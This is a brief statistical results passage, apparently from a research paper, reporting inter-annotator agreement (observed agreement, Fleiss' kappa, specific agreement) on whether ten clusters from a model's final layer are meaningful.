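> Three annotators independently answered "Is this cluster meaningful?" with "yes", "no" or "don't know" for 10 clusters drawn at random from the 1,000 in the model's final layer. They gave 24 "yes" and 6 "no" answers, never chose "don't know", and left no blanks. They unanimously accepted seven clusters, unanimously rejected one, and split two to one on the other two. All agreement figures compare the annotators' answers with each other, before any discussion. Pairs of annotators agreed in 26 of 30 comparisons (observed agreement 0.87, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.00). Fleiss' kappa, which the researchers had chosen in advance and calculated with `fleiss_kappa()` in statsmodels (default method), was 0.58 (95% interval −0.07 to 1.00). For single pairs of annotators it ranged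 from 0.38 to 0.73. Both intervals come from a bootstrap over clusters, and the interval for kappa leaves out the 2.8% of draws in which kappa was undefined. Specific agreement was 0.92 on "yes" and 0.67 on "no". The annotators usually agreed on which clusters were meaningful, but they unanimously rejected only one, so these data can't show whether people reliably recognise meaningless clusters. Table A contains every individual answer.
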